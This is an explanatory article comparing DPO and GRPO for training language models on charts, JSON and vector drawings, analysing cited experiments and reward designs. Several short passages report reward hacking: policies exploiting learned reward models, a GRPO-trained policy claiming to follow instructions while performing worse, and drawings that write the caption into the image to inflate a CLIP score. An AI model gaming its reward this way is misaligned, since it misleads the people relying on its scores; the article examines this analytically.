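# DPO or GRPO for structured and multimodal outputs: what the comparisons show

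## How DPO and GRPO train a model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are two methods for improving a large language model after it has learned to write fluent text. Both use several answers to the same prompt and train the model to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. DPO learns from pairs of answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". GRPO learns from numerical scores on a group of answers that the model has just produced. DPO dates from May 2023 and GRPO from February 2024. Developers have since applied both well beyond chat, including to structured output and multimodal tasks. Structured output is text that a program must be able to parse or run, such as JSON records, SQL queries or plotting scripts. Multimodal tasks have input or output that includes images, 3D shapes or other non-text data.

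Papers on structured and multimodal outputs often recommend GRPO over DPO. But GRPO and DPO runs usually differ in much more than the formula, and most of those other differences come from habit.

### The policy and its reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, the system being trained is called the "policy". Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

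Before applying DPO or GRPO, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers token by token. SFT can get a model to produce valid JSON most of the time. However, it doesn't learn from bad answers, and when the output is a plotting script, it compares the model's script with the example script, not the charts they draw.

A frozen copy of the model, normally from the end of SFT, then serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for keeping the policy near it. A learned reward is accurate only on answers like those in its own training data, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward $r$:

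$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution lies from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

### DPO on one pair

Until 2023 the standard way to pursue this objective had two stages. Developers asked people to choose between answers and fitted a separate reward model to the choices. They then trained the policy against that reward model, commonly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model can drop out. The policy $\pi^*$ that solves the objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divides by a number $Z(x)$ so that all the probabilities add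 up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where the log-ratio $h^*(x,y)=\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ compares the two models on one answer. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute in practice. But it is the same for every answer to one prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. A difference of rewards is all that the common Bradley–Terry model of preferences needs: it sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is then

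$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\right),$$

where $h_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$.

In the original DPO procedure, the developer samples two answers per prompt from the SFT model, obtains a label showing which is better, and stores the pair. For each pair, the training program computes the log-probability of each answer under both the policy and the reference model, calculates the loss from these four numbers, and adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. The model generates no new text during training.

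Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta=0.1$ by default. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5=0.693$. After some training, the chosen answer might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer a log-ratio of −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The bracket is then $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. The weight on this pair's gradient also falls, from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.5)=0.378$, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less effect on training. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarisation model without this weight, simply raising the probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones, the model repeated the word "when" over and over.

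The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.474, although the chosen answer has become less probable than before training. Many developers therefore add a second term that directly rewards probability on the chosen answer, as SFT does, so two runs called DPO may use different losses. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, found the added term crucial for preventing training collapse when they applied DPO-style losses to larger sets of answers. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, saw no benefit from it on mathematics, which they attributed to their chosen answers not having lost much probability without it.

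### GRPO on one group

PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's language model for mathematics, introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that replaces this prediction with the average score of several answers to the same question.

One step runs as follows. The current policy, which for this step bears the name $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ answers to a prompt. A reward function scores each answer, giving $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from every score and divides by the group's standard deviation $d$. The result is the answer's advantage,

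$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{d},$$

which the program assigns to every token of the answer. The $t$-th token of answer $i$ then contributes

$$J_{i,t}=\min\left(\hat{A}_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ \hat{A}_i\,c_{i,t}\right)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right],$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The number $c_{i,t}$ is the same ratio after clipping, which replaces any value outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer limit. The program averages $J_{i,t}$ over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers, and adjusts $\theta$ to increase the result.

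If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +1.73 and the other three would get −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when one wrong field makes a JSON record fail, the tokens in the correct fields get a negative advantage too.

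Clipping limits how far the policy can move on one batch of answers. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, it removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token in a good answer once that probability has grown by 20 per cent, and to lower the probability of a token in a bad answer once it has shrunk by 20 per cent. Clipping has an effect only if the program makes several updates on the same answers. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update after each round of sampling, so $\rho$ equals 1 during that update and clipping has no effect.

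The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, as the reference term in the DPO loss does. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as $q-\log q-1$, with $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. The estimate is zero where the two models agree and 0.193 for a token that the policy makes twice as probable as the reference model does. Multiplied by the paper's coefficient of 0.04, that is about 0.008, which is small compared with an advantage of 1. Many later runs omit the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the objective without it.

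### Groups and pairs that carry no signal

If all answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes only the KL penalty, if there is one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how often this happens with right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is all right or all wrong with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For $G=8$, that is under 1 per cent when the policy succeeds half the time and 66 per cent when it succeeds one time in twenty. Across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a mathematics collection with measured solve rates, the paper puts the share at 44 per cent for groups of eight.

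DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which every response gets the same reward. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how much weight hard and easy prompts receive. Papers call several of these versions simply GRPO.

DPO has the same blind spot when a checker supplies the labels: with eight right answers or eight wrong ones, there is no pair to form. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts in their DPO runs on mathematics, and in one data mixture that meant roughly half of the mathematical prompts in each batch. (For right-or-wrong rewards the resemblance goes further, since *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives both gradients, clipping aside, from the same contrasts between a right and a wrong answer, with different weights.)

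### Where the scores and labels come from

A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed rule or program computes. The program may compare a final answer with the known one, check that a JSON record parses, or check the record against a schema. An execution-based reward is a verifiable reward that comes from running the output, such as a query against a database or a script against tests. A judged reward comes from a judge model, which is a language or vision-language model instructed to grade the output. If the only problem is syntax, constrained decoding can fix it without training by blocking every token that would break a given grammar as the model writes.

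The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe that used PPO and replaced the reward model with a checking function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the pairing with GRPO standard. It describes a reasoning model whose first version learned from two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The developers did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs.

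Real rewards for structured output often mix the types. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision*, used GRPO to train models that answer a question about a table and draw a matching chart. An output that is not a valid JSON object with an answer and a script gets zero. For the rest the reward is

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{text}}+0.25\,R_{\text{code}}+0.25\,R_{\text{vis}}.$$

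A language model grades the text answer, which counts for half of the reward. The code and the finished chart count for a quarter each. Half of the code score depends on whether the script runs, and the other half on a language model's rating of how well it fits the request. A vision-language model grades the chart. Suppose the answer is right (1), the script runs but misses the request (0.5), and the chart scores 0.8. The reward is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.2 = 0.825. Once an output passes the format check, running the code determines one eighth of the maximum reward and judge models determine the other seven eighths, so little of the reward is verifiable.

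Rewards from verifiers and from judges can both fail. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trained policies on judge scores with both DPO and GRPO. The pairwise judge that agreed best with known preferences produced a poor policy under GRPO. That policy said it had followed the instructions, and it scored below the untrained model on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions.

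The DPO loss requires a label for which of two answers is better, and a parser or a test suite can provide that as well as a person can. Much of the literature nonetheless treats DPO as the method for human preferences and GRPO as the method for verifiable rewards, though nothing in the formulas supports this division. Rahman and colleagues describe DPO as a way to align models with human preferences on safety, factual accuracy and style, as opposed to execution correctness. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, even lists the removal of DPO's loss as an effect of rewards from execution.

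The original DPO and GRPO papers did not follow this division either. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six pairs per opening without human labels. A table of training methods in *DeepSeekMath* lists a rule as the reward source for DPO and a learned model as the source for GRPO, the reverse of today's usual practice. More recent work uses the same source of feedback for both algorithms. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same answer checker for DPO and GRPO on mathematics, and the same reward model for both on open-ended requests. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) uses a judge's score both as the reward for GRPO and to pick the preferred answer in each pair for DPO.

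Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) come close to a controlled test of the point in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. For every method, they sampled eight fresh answers to each Python problem and ran the same tests on them. For DPO, they paired two programs whenever one passed every test the other passed and at least one more. On MBPP, a set of short problems, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 39.7 per cent after training with DPO and 41.5 or 42.5 per cent with GRPO, depending on the reward. The DPO figure had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across three training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 66.3 per cent with DPO and 66.5 or 66.6 per cent with GRPO. GRPO's lead was therefore largely within the variation between runs.

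### Offline, semi-online and online training

Unlike the original DPO procedure, Yamashita and colleagues sampled new answers for every update. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the range from offline to online training with one number, $s$, which is how many updates pass before the program that generates answers receives the policy's latest parameters. Offline training samples all answers beforehand and never replaces them ($s=\infty$). Online training gives the generator the latest parameters at every update ($s=1$). Semi-online training is in between, and they tried values of 5, 10 and 100.

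The DPO loss works at any of these settings, and even with answers from a different model. GRPO's formula, however, assumes answers from the current policy or a very recent version of it, with the ratio $\rho$ correcting for small lags. Lanchantin and colleagues considered larger lags poorly understood in theory and ran GRPO only at $s=1$. By default, DPO therefore trains on older answers than GRPO does.

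### Six things that can differ besides the name

A comparison between a "DPO run" and a "GRPO run" isolates the algorithm only as far as the following stay equal.

1. Freshness of samples. Offline pairs show the policy mistakes that an earlier model made. Fresh answers show its present ones.

2. Answers used per prompt. Standard DPO uses two, while GRPO uses the whole group, 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* and eight in the chart experiment of Rahman and colleagues. DPO can use more as well. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version for full rankings, and Leng and colleagues trained on eight good and eight bad answers at once. The latter found consistent gains over single pairs, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues, who averaged the DPO loss over all right–wrong pairs in a group, found no substantial change.

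3. Use of reward size or only order. Let four answers score 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of about +1.10, +0.88, −0.88 and −1.10, so the near-miss gets almost as much credit as the winner. Once the answers are in pairs, DPO treats 1 against 0.9 exactly like 1 against 0. With right-or-wrong rewards this difference vanishes, since there is no size beyond the order. Nor does GRPO preserve size across prompts: scores of 0.81, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.80 also yield +1, +1, −1 and −1, which can turn a judge's noise into a full-strength update.

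4. Content of the reward. Two runs may optimise different things, and this can matter more than the loss. Yamashita and colleagues had a small policy assemble programs that print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11, and a combined word for multiples of both, with one test for each number from 1 to 60. GRPO with the share of passed tests as its reward reached an average of 98.07 per cent after 153,600 sampled programs. The probability of passing the test for 33, the only number in the range that needs the combined word, was 0.03 per cent. With a reward for complete success only, GRPO never reached a 90 per cent chance of a fully correct program within 512,000 samples, because it got no signal from partly correct ones.

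5. Compute. Offline DPO pays for its answers once and can reuse them. GRPO must keep generating and scoring: one pass over the roughly 144,000 questions of *DeepSeekMath*, at 64 answers each, would take more than nine million answers. The formula itself is cheap. Yamashita and colleagues found that replacing GRPO's loss with their own extension of DPO to partial rankings added less than 0.1 per cent to training time on code. Online DPO gives up most of the saving on generation, though it still needs only two answers per prompt in the update, which reduces memory use.

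6. Starting model. One run may begin from a general chat model and the other from a model that has already had SFT on the task. The formula for unanimous groups shows how much this can matter. If SFT lifts the rate of correct outputs from 5 to 50 per cent, the share of groups of eight without any signal falls from two thirds to under one per cent, and the algorithm that comes second gets the credit for whatever it learns from them.

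## Charts from tables: a recommendation without a DPO run

Rahman and colleagues, whose chart reward served as an example above, compare DPO with GRPO in their appendix and call GRPO "more suitable for tasks requiring structured outputs and multimodal optimization". But they never ran DPO, leaving it out of their baselines because it needs preference data, which they describe as not readily available for their benchmark. Their recommendation therefore rests on the argument that DPO learns from pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop, while GRPO works on whole groups and keeps the stability of PPO.

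Each item in the Text2Vis benchmark consists of a data table, a question, a reference answer and a reference plotting script. One question is which year had the largest growth in the share of renewables. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight chat model, plotted growth in quantity instead of share and gave the wrong year.

### What the reward favours

For outputs that pass the format gate, the weights are 0.5 for the text answer and 0.25 each for the code and the chart. Rahman and colleagues chose these weights through a small grid search because they gave the best trade-off on validation data.

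Suppose three answers to the renewables question pass the gate. (The scores are invented, and the chart score is taken as 0 where there is no chart.)

| Answer | Text | Script runs | Script fits request | Chart | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year, working script | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | +1.32 |
| Wrong year, working script | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −1.10 |
| Right year, crashing script | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | −0.23 |

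The mean reward is 0.671 and the standard deviation is 0.202. GRPO heavily penalizes the response with a working script and a good chart, because its text answer is wrong, and only lightly penalizes the one whose script crashes. If the group contained only these two responses, the one with the crashing script would get an advantage of +1, and training would make every token of that script more probable. This happens because, under the reward weights, a response with a wrong text answer receives at most 0.5, however good its chart, while one with a fully correct text answer receives at least 0.5, however bad its code.

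The benchmark's pass criterion treats the two failures alike. An output passes only if the script runs, the text answer matches, and the chart scores at least 3.5 out of 5 for both readability and correctness. *OpusAnimation* (2025), which trains a model to write code for animated charts, penalizes crashes more heavily, setting both the code score and the video score to −0.25 when the code fails to render.

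### Preference pairs from the same scores

The scores in the table also rank the answers, and DPO needs only that ranking. Three answers with different rewards give three pairs, and eight give up to 28, so Rahman and colleagues could have built up to 48,972 pairs from their 1,749 training prompts. Sampling eight answers per prompt once would mean generating and scoring 13,992 answers, half as many as their GRPO runs generated in two passes over the data.

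Zhang, Cao and Liao (2025) had already built DPO pairs for plotting scripts from automatic scores in *Enhancing Chart-to-Code Generation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, nine months before the Text2Vis experiment appeared. *IntroSVG* (2026) does the same for vector drawings (SVG files, which describe an image in code). Its developers sampled five drawings for each of 10,000 prompts, had a model rate the rendered images from 1 to 100, and selected preference pairs from the ratings. So a DPO run was possible even though the benchmark ships without preference data.

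### GRPO against supervised fine-tuning

Rahman and colleagues tested GRPO against SFT. They trained the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO on the 1,749 items and tested them on 236 others. They trained the SFT baselines for five passes on the reference outputs for the same training items. GPT-4o graded the test outputs.

| Model | Script runs (%) | Answer matches (%) | Readability (1–5) | Chart correctness (1–5) | Pass rate (%) |
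|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, zero-shot | 77 | 27 | 2.81 | 2.69 | 13 |
| 7B, SFT | 85 | 30 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 16 |
| 7B, GRPO | 91 | 31 | 3.84 | 3.86 | 22 |
| 14B, zero-shot | 78 | 29 | 3.12 | 2.94 | 14 |
| 14B, SFT | 87 | 36 | 3.42 | 3.28 | 18 |
| 14B, GRPO | 97 | 35 | 4.10 | 4.03 | 29 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 87 | 39 | 3.32 | 3.30 | 30 |

With 236 test items, one percentage point is between two and three items, so the 14B model's one-point deficit to GPT-4o means little. Assuming independent samples, its 11-point lead over SFT is nearly three standard errors, and the six-point lead at 7B is about 1.7. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

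The text answer accounts for half the reward, but GRPO did no better on it than SFT, with 31 per cent against 30 at 7B and 35 against 36 at 14B. GRPO did improve the code and the charts. Among the 14B model's matching answers, about half passed after SFT and more than four fifths after GRPO. The share of scripts that run also rose, and it is the cleanest of these measures because it doesn't depend on a judge model.

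GRPO also beat SFT on other benchmarks. On VisEval, a set of chart requests over databases with several tables, 64 per cent of the 7B model's scripts ran after SFT and 72 per cent after GRPO. On NVBench, a larger collection, 82 per cent ran after SFT and 93 per cent after GRPO. Rahman and colleagues also applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B, whose pass rate rose from 8 to 15 per cent, and to a 3B version of Qwen2.5. The share of the 3B model's scripts that ran rose from 67 to 88 per cent, but its pass rate rose only from 3 to 4 per cent because its text answers did not improve.

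These results are good evidence that training on scored samples beats imitation of reference scripts on this task. They are weaker evidence for GRPO in particular, because the GRPO runs received thousands of verdicts from judge models on the policy's own outputs and the SFT runs received none. Rahman and colleagues did not include a control that used the judges without GRPO, such as sampling eight answers per prompt and applying SFT to the one the judges scored highest.

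Their reward ablation supports the same conclusion. With the full reward, the 7B model reached a pass rate of 22 per cent. When GRPO used only one part of the reward, it reached 13 per cent (format), 11 (text answer), 14 (code) or 14 (chart), all below SFT's 16 per cent. So changing the reward while keeping GRPO changed the pass rate by up to 11 points, more than the six-point gap between GRPO and SFT at this size. The run that rewarded only the text answer fell below the untrained model's 13 per cent, though it matched the reference answer almost as often as the full system did. Removing only the format reward lowered the pass rate by five points.

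Group size also mattered. With four answers per prompt instead of eight, the pass rate was 17 per cent, one percentage point above SFT. Rahman and colleagues take this to mean that more candidates give a stronger learning signal. They may be right, but over the same prompts and passes, the larger group also doubles the number of scored answers, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

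### Judge models for rendered output

Judge models determine most of the reward, so a policy could learn to raise their scores without drawing better charts. This risk looks larger given the judges used for the 7B policy. The text judge was Qwen2.5-7B, the same model the policy was trained from, and the chart judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model of similar size.

Two checks by Rahman and colleagues count against a large effect. On 200 samples, these judges' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.85 to 0.97. Two people also graded the outputs for all 236 test items without seeing the automatic scores, and their ratings correlated with the automatic ones at 0.88 for both readability and chart correctness.

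*Breaking the SFT Plateau* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same chart judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, less reliable. The paper studies chart-to-code generation, in which a model writes a script to reproduce a chart from its image. The team compared several automatic graders with human ratings on 200 rendered charts. GPT-4.1's scores matched the human ratings best, followed by those of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's matched worst. The team used the 72B model for training. Their judge compares two images, while the Text2Vis judge checks one chart against a question, so this result doesn't refute the Text2Vis finding. It is still a reason not to assume that any vision-language model will do.

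Work on vector drawings shows how a reward for rendered output can fail. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) scores a drawing with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a caption. A program can get a high score by writing the caption into the picture. To prevent this, the parser rejects every output that contains SVG text elements, which sets the format reward to zero and cancels the image reward. *RULER* (2026) instead gives the judge a rubric for each prompt that requires the drawing to convey the concept visually and marks down readable text. Neither remedy transfers easily to charts, which need titles and labels. *Chart2SVG* (2026), which converts chart images into editable SVG code, combines several image metrics with a reward for code that parses and renders.

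### The claim of stability

Rahman and colleagues also credit GRPO with "PPO-like stability" in their appendix. Their evidence is a set of sample curves covering 150 steps of the 14B GRPO run: answer length, gradient size, KL divergence, loss, average reward and the spread of rewards. These curves can show that one GRPO run did not break down, but without curves for PPO or DPO they can't show how stable GRPO is relative to either. The falling spread of rewards is also ambiguous, because it would appear both in a healthy run and in one whose answers had become alike.

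The published settings make the curves harder to interpret, because two passes over 1,749 prompts at the stated 384 groups per update would give about nine updates, not 150.

Rahman and colleagues say GRPO was more effective than PPO in preliminary experiments, but they give no numbers. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* compares the two methods using the same starting model, rewards and data. After 1,020 steps, GRPO scored better on every quality metric, while PPO produced more varied drawings. This supports choosing GRPO over PPO for this kind of output, but it doesn't show how either compares with DPO.

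A run of 150 steps may also be too short for training problems to appear. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under a length limit. Under GRPO, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps. They attribute this to the way GRPO handles a reward with several parts, and the Text2Vis reward also has several parts.

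### Differences that disappear in the sum

GRPO adds up the parts of a reward before it compares the answers in a group. Take two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are −1 and +1. If the better answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Meeting two requirements gets no more reinforcement than meeting one. (Liu and colleagues print ±0.71 in both cases because they use the sample standard deviation.)

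Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), is a variant of GRPO and unrelated to DPO despite the name. It computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group and adds these up:

$$A_i=\sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{d_k},$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward of answer $i$, $\bar r_k$ and $d_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the scale steady. Before that last step, the totals 0 and 1 give advantages of ±1, and the totals 0 and 2 give ±2.

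GDPO does not help in every case. Liu and colleagues mention three answers that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from them. They expect GDPO to give non-zero advantages, but when the two rewards have equal weights, their advantages cancel exactly.

Normalising each part separately also changes the effect of the weights. For the three chart answers above, with the same weights, GDPO gives +0.69 to the right year with a working script, −0.34 to the wrong year with a working script, and −0.35 to the right year with a crashing script. It penalises the two errors about equally, whereas GRPO penalised the wrong year almost five times as much as the crash. The code scores in this group range only from 0.5 to 1, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the difference. Whether that is an improvement depends on how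 bad a crash is, but a developer who tuned the weights for GRPO could not reuse them for GDPO.

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tasks without images. In tool calling, a model must produce a correctly structured request to an outside program, with one reward for the format and one for the content. Over five training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy was 30.2 per cent with GRPO and 32.8 per cent with GDPO, and the share of outputs in the right format was 76.3 per cent with GRPO and 80.7 per cent with GDPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. This does distinguish total rewards of 0 and 1 from total rewards of 0 and 2, but 0 per cent of the model's outputs were in the right format.

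On AIME, a set of contest problems, the 1.5B reasoning model solved 23.1 per cent after GRPO and 29.4 per cent after GDPO. Before training it had solved 29.8 per cent, but 91.5 per cent of its answers were over the length limit. GDPO cut that share to 6.5 per cent. On programming tasks with three rewards, pass rates hardly differed (68.1 per cent for GRPO and 67.8 per cent for GDPO on one of the test sets), but GDPO led to fewer crashes and fewer overlong answers.

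Another of their findings may matter more for charts. When one reward is much easier to get than another, lowering its weight does little. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, a 7B model's AIME score rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. The format gate in the Text2Vis reward is a condition of this kind. A second condition, rewarding the text answer only if the script runs, would cut the reward for the answer whose script crashes from 0.625 to 0.125.

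Researchers have begun to use GDPO on multimodal tasks. *APE* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite prompts for image generators, switches from GRPO to GDPO when a vision-language model scores several test points per image. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO and GDPO as baselines on questions about medical images, with a reward that sums scores for answer quality, the validity of the reasoning steps and length. Both baselines assign one advantage to a whole answer. The paper's own method penalises the tokens of early faulty steps most heavily when the final answer is wrong, and it scored higher on average than either baseline.

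DPO loses the same information as GRPO when a developer ranks answers by their total, since 0 against 1 and 0 against 2 give the same pair. But a developer using pairs can avoid this by comparing the scores separately. Zhang and colleagues scored each plotting script once on its code and once on its rendered image, and kept a pair only if the chosen script won on both. On a test set with known winners, this raised the share of correctly labelled pairs from 96.5 per cent with the image score alone to 99.8 per cent, and dropped about one pair in seven. A similar rule for the chart answers above, requiring the winner to be at least as good on every part, would keep only the pair that prefers the right year with a working script to the right year with a crashing one.

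### The chart-to-code study that ran both

Ma and colleagues ran both DPO and GRPO on charts. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B after SFT on 2.8 million pairs of charts and scripts, when more SFT data no longer helped. They tested on ChartMimic, a chart-to-code benchmark with two scores out of 100. The low-level score is computed from text, layout, chart type and colour, and the high-level score comes from GPT-4o.

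| Training | Low-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 73.0 | 77.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 74.0 | 78.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 78.6 | 83.8 |

GRPO gained five to six points and DPO about one, but the two runs used different training material. For DPO, GPT-4.1 altered two or three attributes of each reference script, and the altered script became the rejected answer. The policy therefore trained on mistakes that another model had made on purpose. For GRPO, the policy wrote eight new scripts per chart during training. Rules compared their data values, chart types, layout and labels with the reference, a sandbox ran them, and in a second stage the 72B judge compared the images. Besides the loss, the runs therefore differed in whether the answers were newly written by the policy, how many answers each prompt had, and what the feedback contained.

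Ma and colleagues explain the result by saying that clear rules can measure how well a script restores a chart, which suits GRPO, whereas "bad" code is hard to define, which hurts DPO. These claims are in tension, because a rule that measures how good a script is can also identify the worse of two scripts. They attribute the gap to their reward design and two-stage training as well as to the algorithm, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

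The visual judge explains little of the gap. In another run, GRPO with only the rule-based and execution rewards scored 78.1 and 82.7 and took 240 GPU hours, compared with 576 for the two-stage version. Reward quality matters a great deal. When the only reward was image similarity measured by InternViT, a general vision model, GRPO scored 75.1 and 78.1, roughly the same as DPO. With similarity measured by DINOv2, another vision model, it scored 75.5 and 79.8.

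The choice of rejected answers probably held DPO back. Ma and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues for the recipe, but adopted only half of it. In the original, the policy also writes its own script for each chart, the training program ranks this script among the altered ones, and the procedure repeats for three rounds with the updated policy. When Zhang and colleagues trained on altered scripts alone, all three of their models did worse than with the full recipe on every measure they reported. With Qwen2-VL-7B, 57.6 per cent of scripts on ChartMimic ran after SFT, 62.1 per cent after the full recipe, and 38.6 per cent after DPO on altered scripts alone.

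Better pairs might not have closed the gap. The full recipe raised the same model's low-level score on ChartMimic only from 41.0 to 42.9, though it used 300 new reference scripts per round, while Ma and colleagues used 33,000 training examples. Zhang and colleagues also ran no GRPO for comparison. The missing DPO run would rank the eight scripts that Ma and colleagues already sampled per chart by the reward they already computed, then train on the result, resampling as the policy changes.

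More recent chart-to-code work has not supplied the missing DPO run. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (2026) compares several methods on ChartMimic, but not DPO, using Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model. The average of the low-level and high-level scores was 73.6 after SFT, 76.2 after GRPO with a visual-similarity reward, 77.0 after distillation from a teacher that sees the reference code, and 78.6 after the paper's own method, which distils from visual feedback.

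## JSON records: DPO and GRPO with different training signals

A JSON record is easier to check than a chart because a parser and a few lines of code can confirm that it is valid and has the required fields, without a judge model. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) compared DPO and GRPO on JSON output using Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. GRPO did better, and Hu and Wu suspect that it explores the space of possible outputs more effectively. But the two runs also learned from different feedback, and the paper's ablations suggest that the feedback mattered more.

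### Recipes as JSON

The model had to write recipes as JSON objects with fields for ingredients, steps and nutritional information. Hu and Wu trained it for 250 steps with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and updates only a small set of added ones, so that training fits on a single consumer graphics card. JSON validity is the share of outputs that parse, and schema compliance measures how many required fields appear. Content accuracy is based on both GPT-4 ratings and word overlap with the reference recipe. All figures are percentages.

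| Method | Structural accuracy | JSON validity | Format consistency | Schema compliance | Content accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.4 | 72.1 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 82.5 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| PPO | 89.1 | 91.5 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| GRPO | 89.7 | 92.1 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 84.5 |
| Constrained decoding | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 79.5 |

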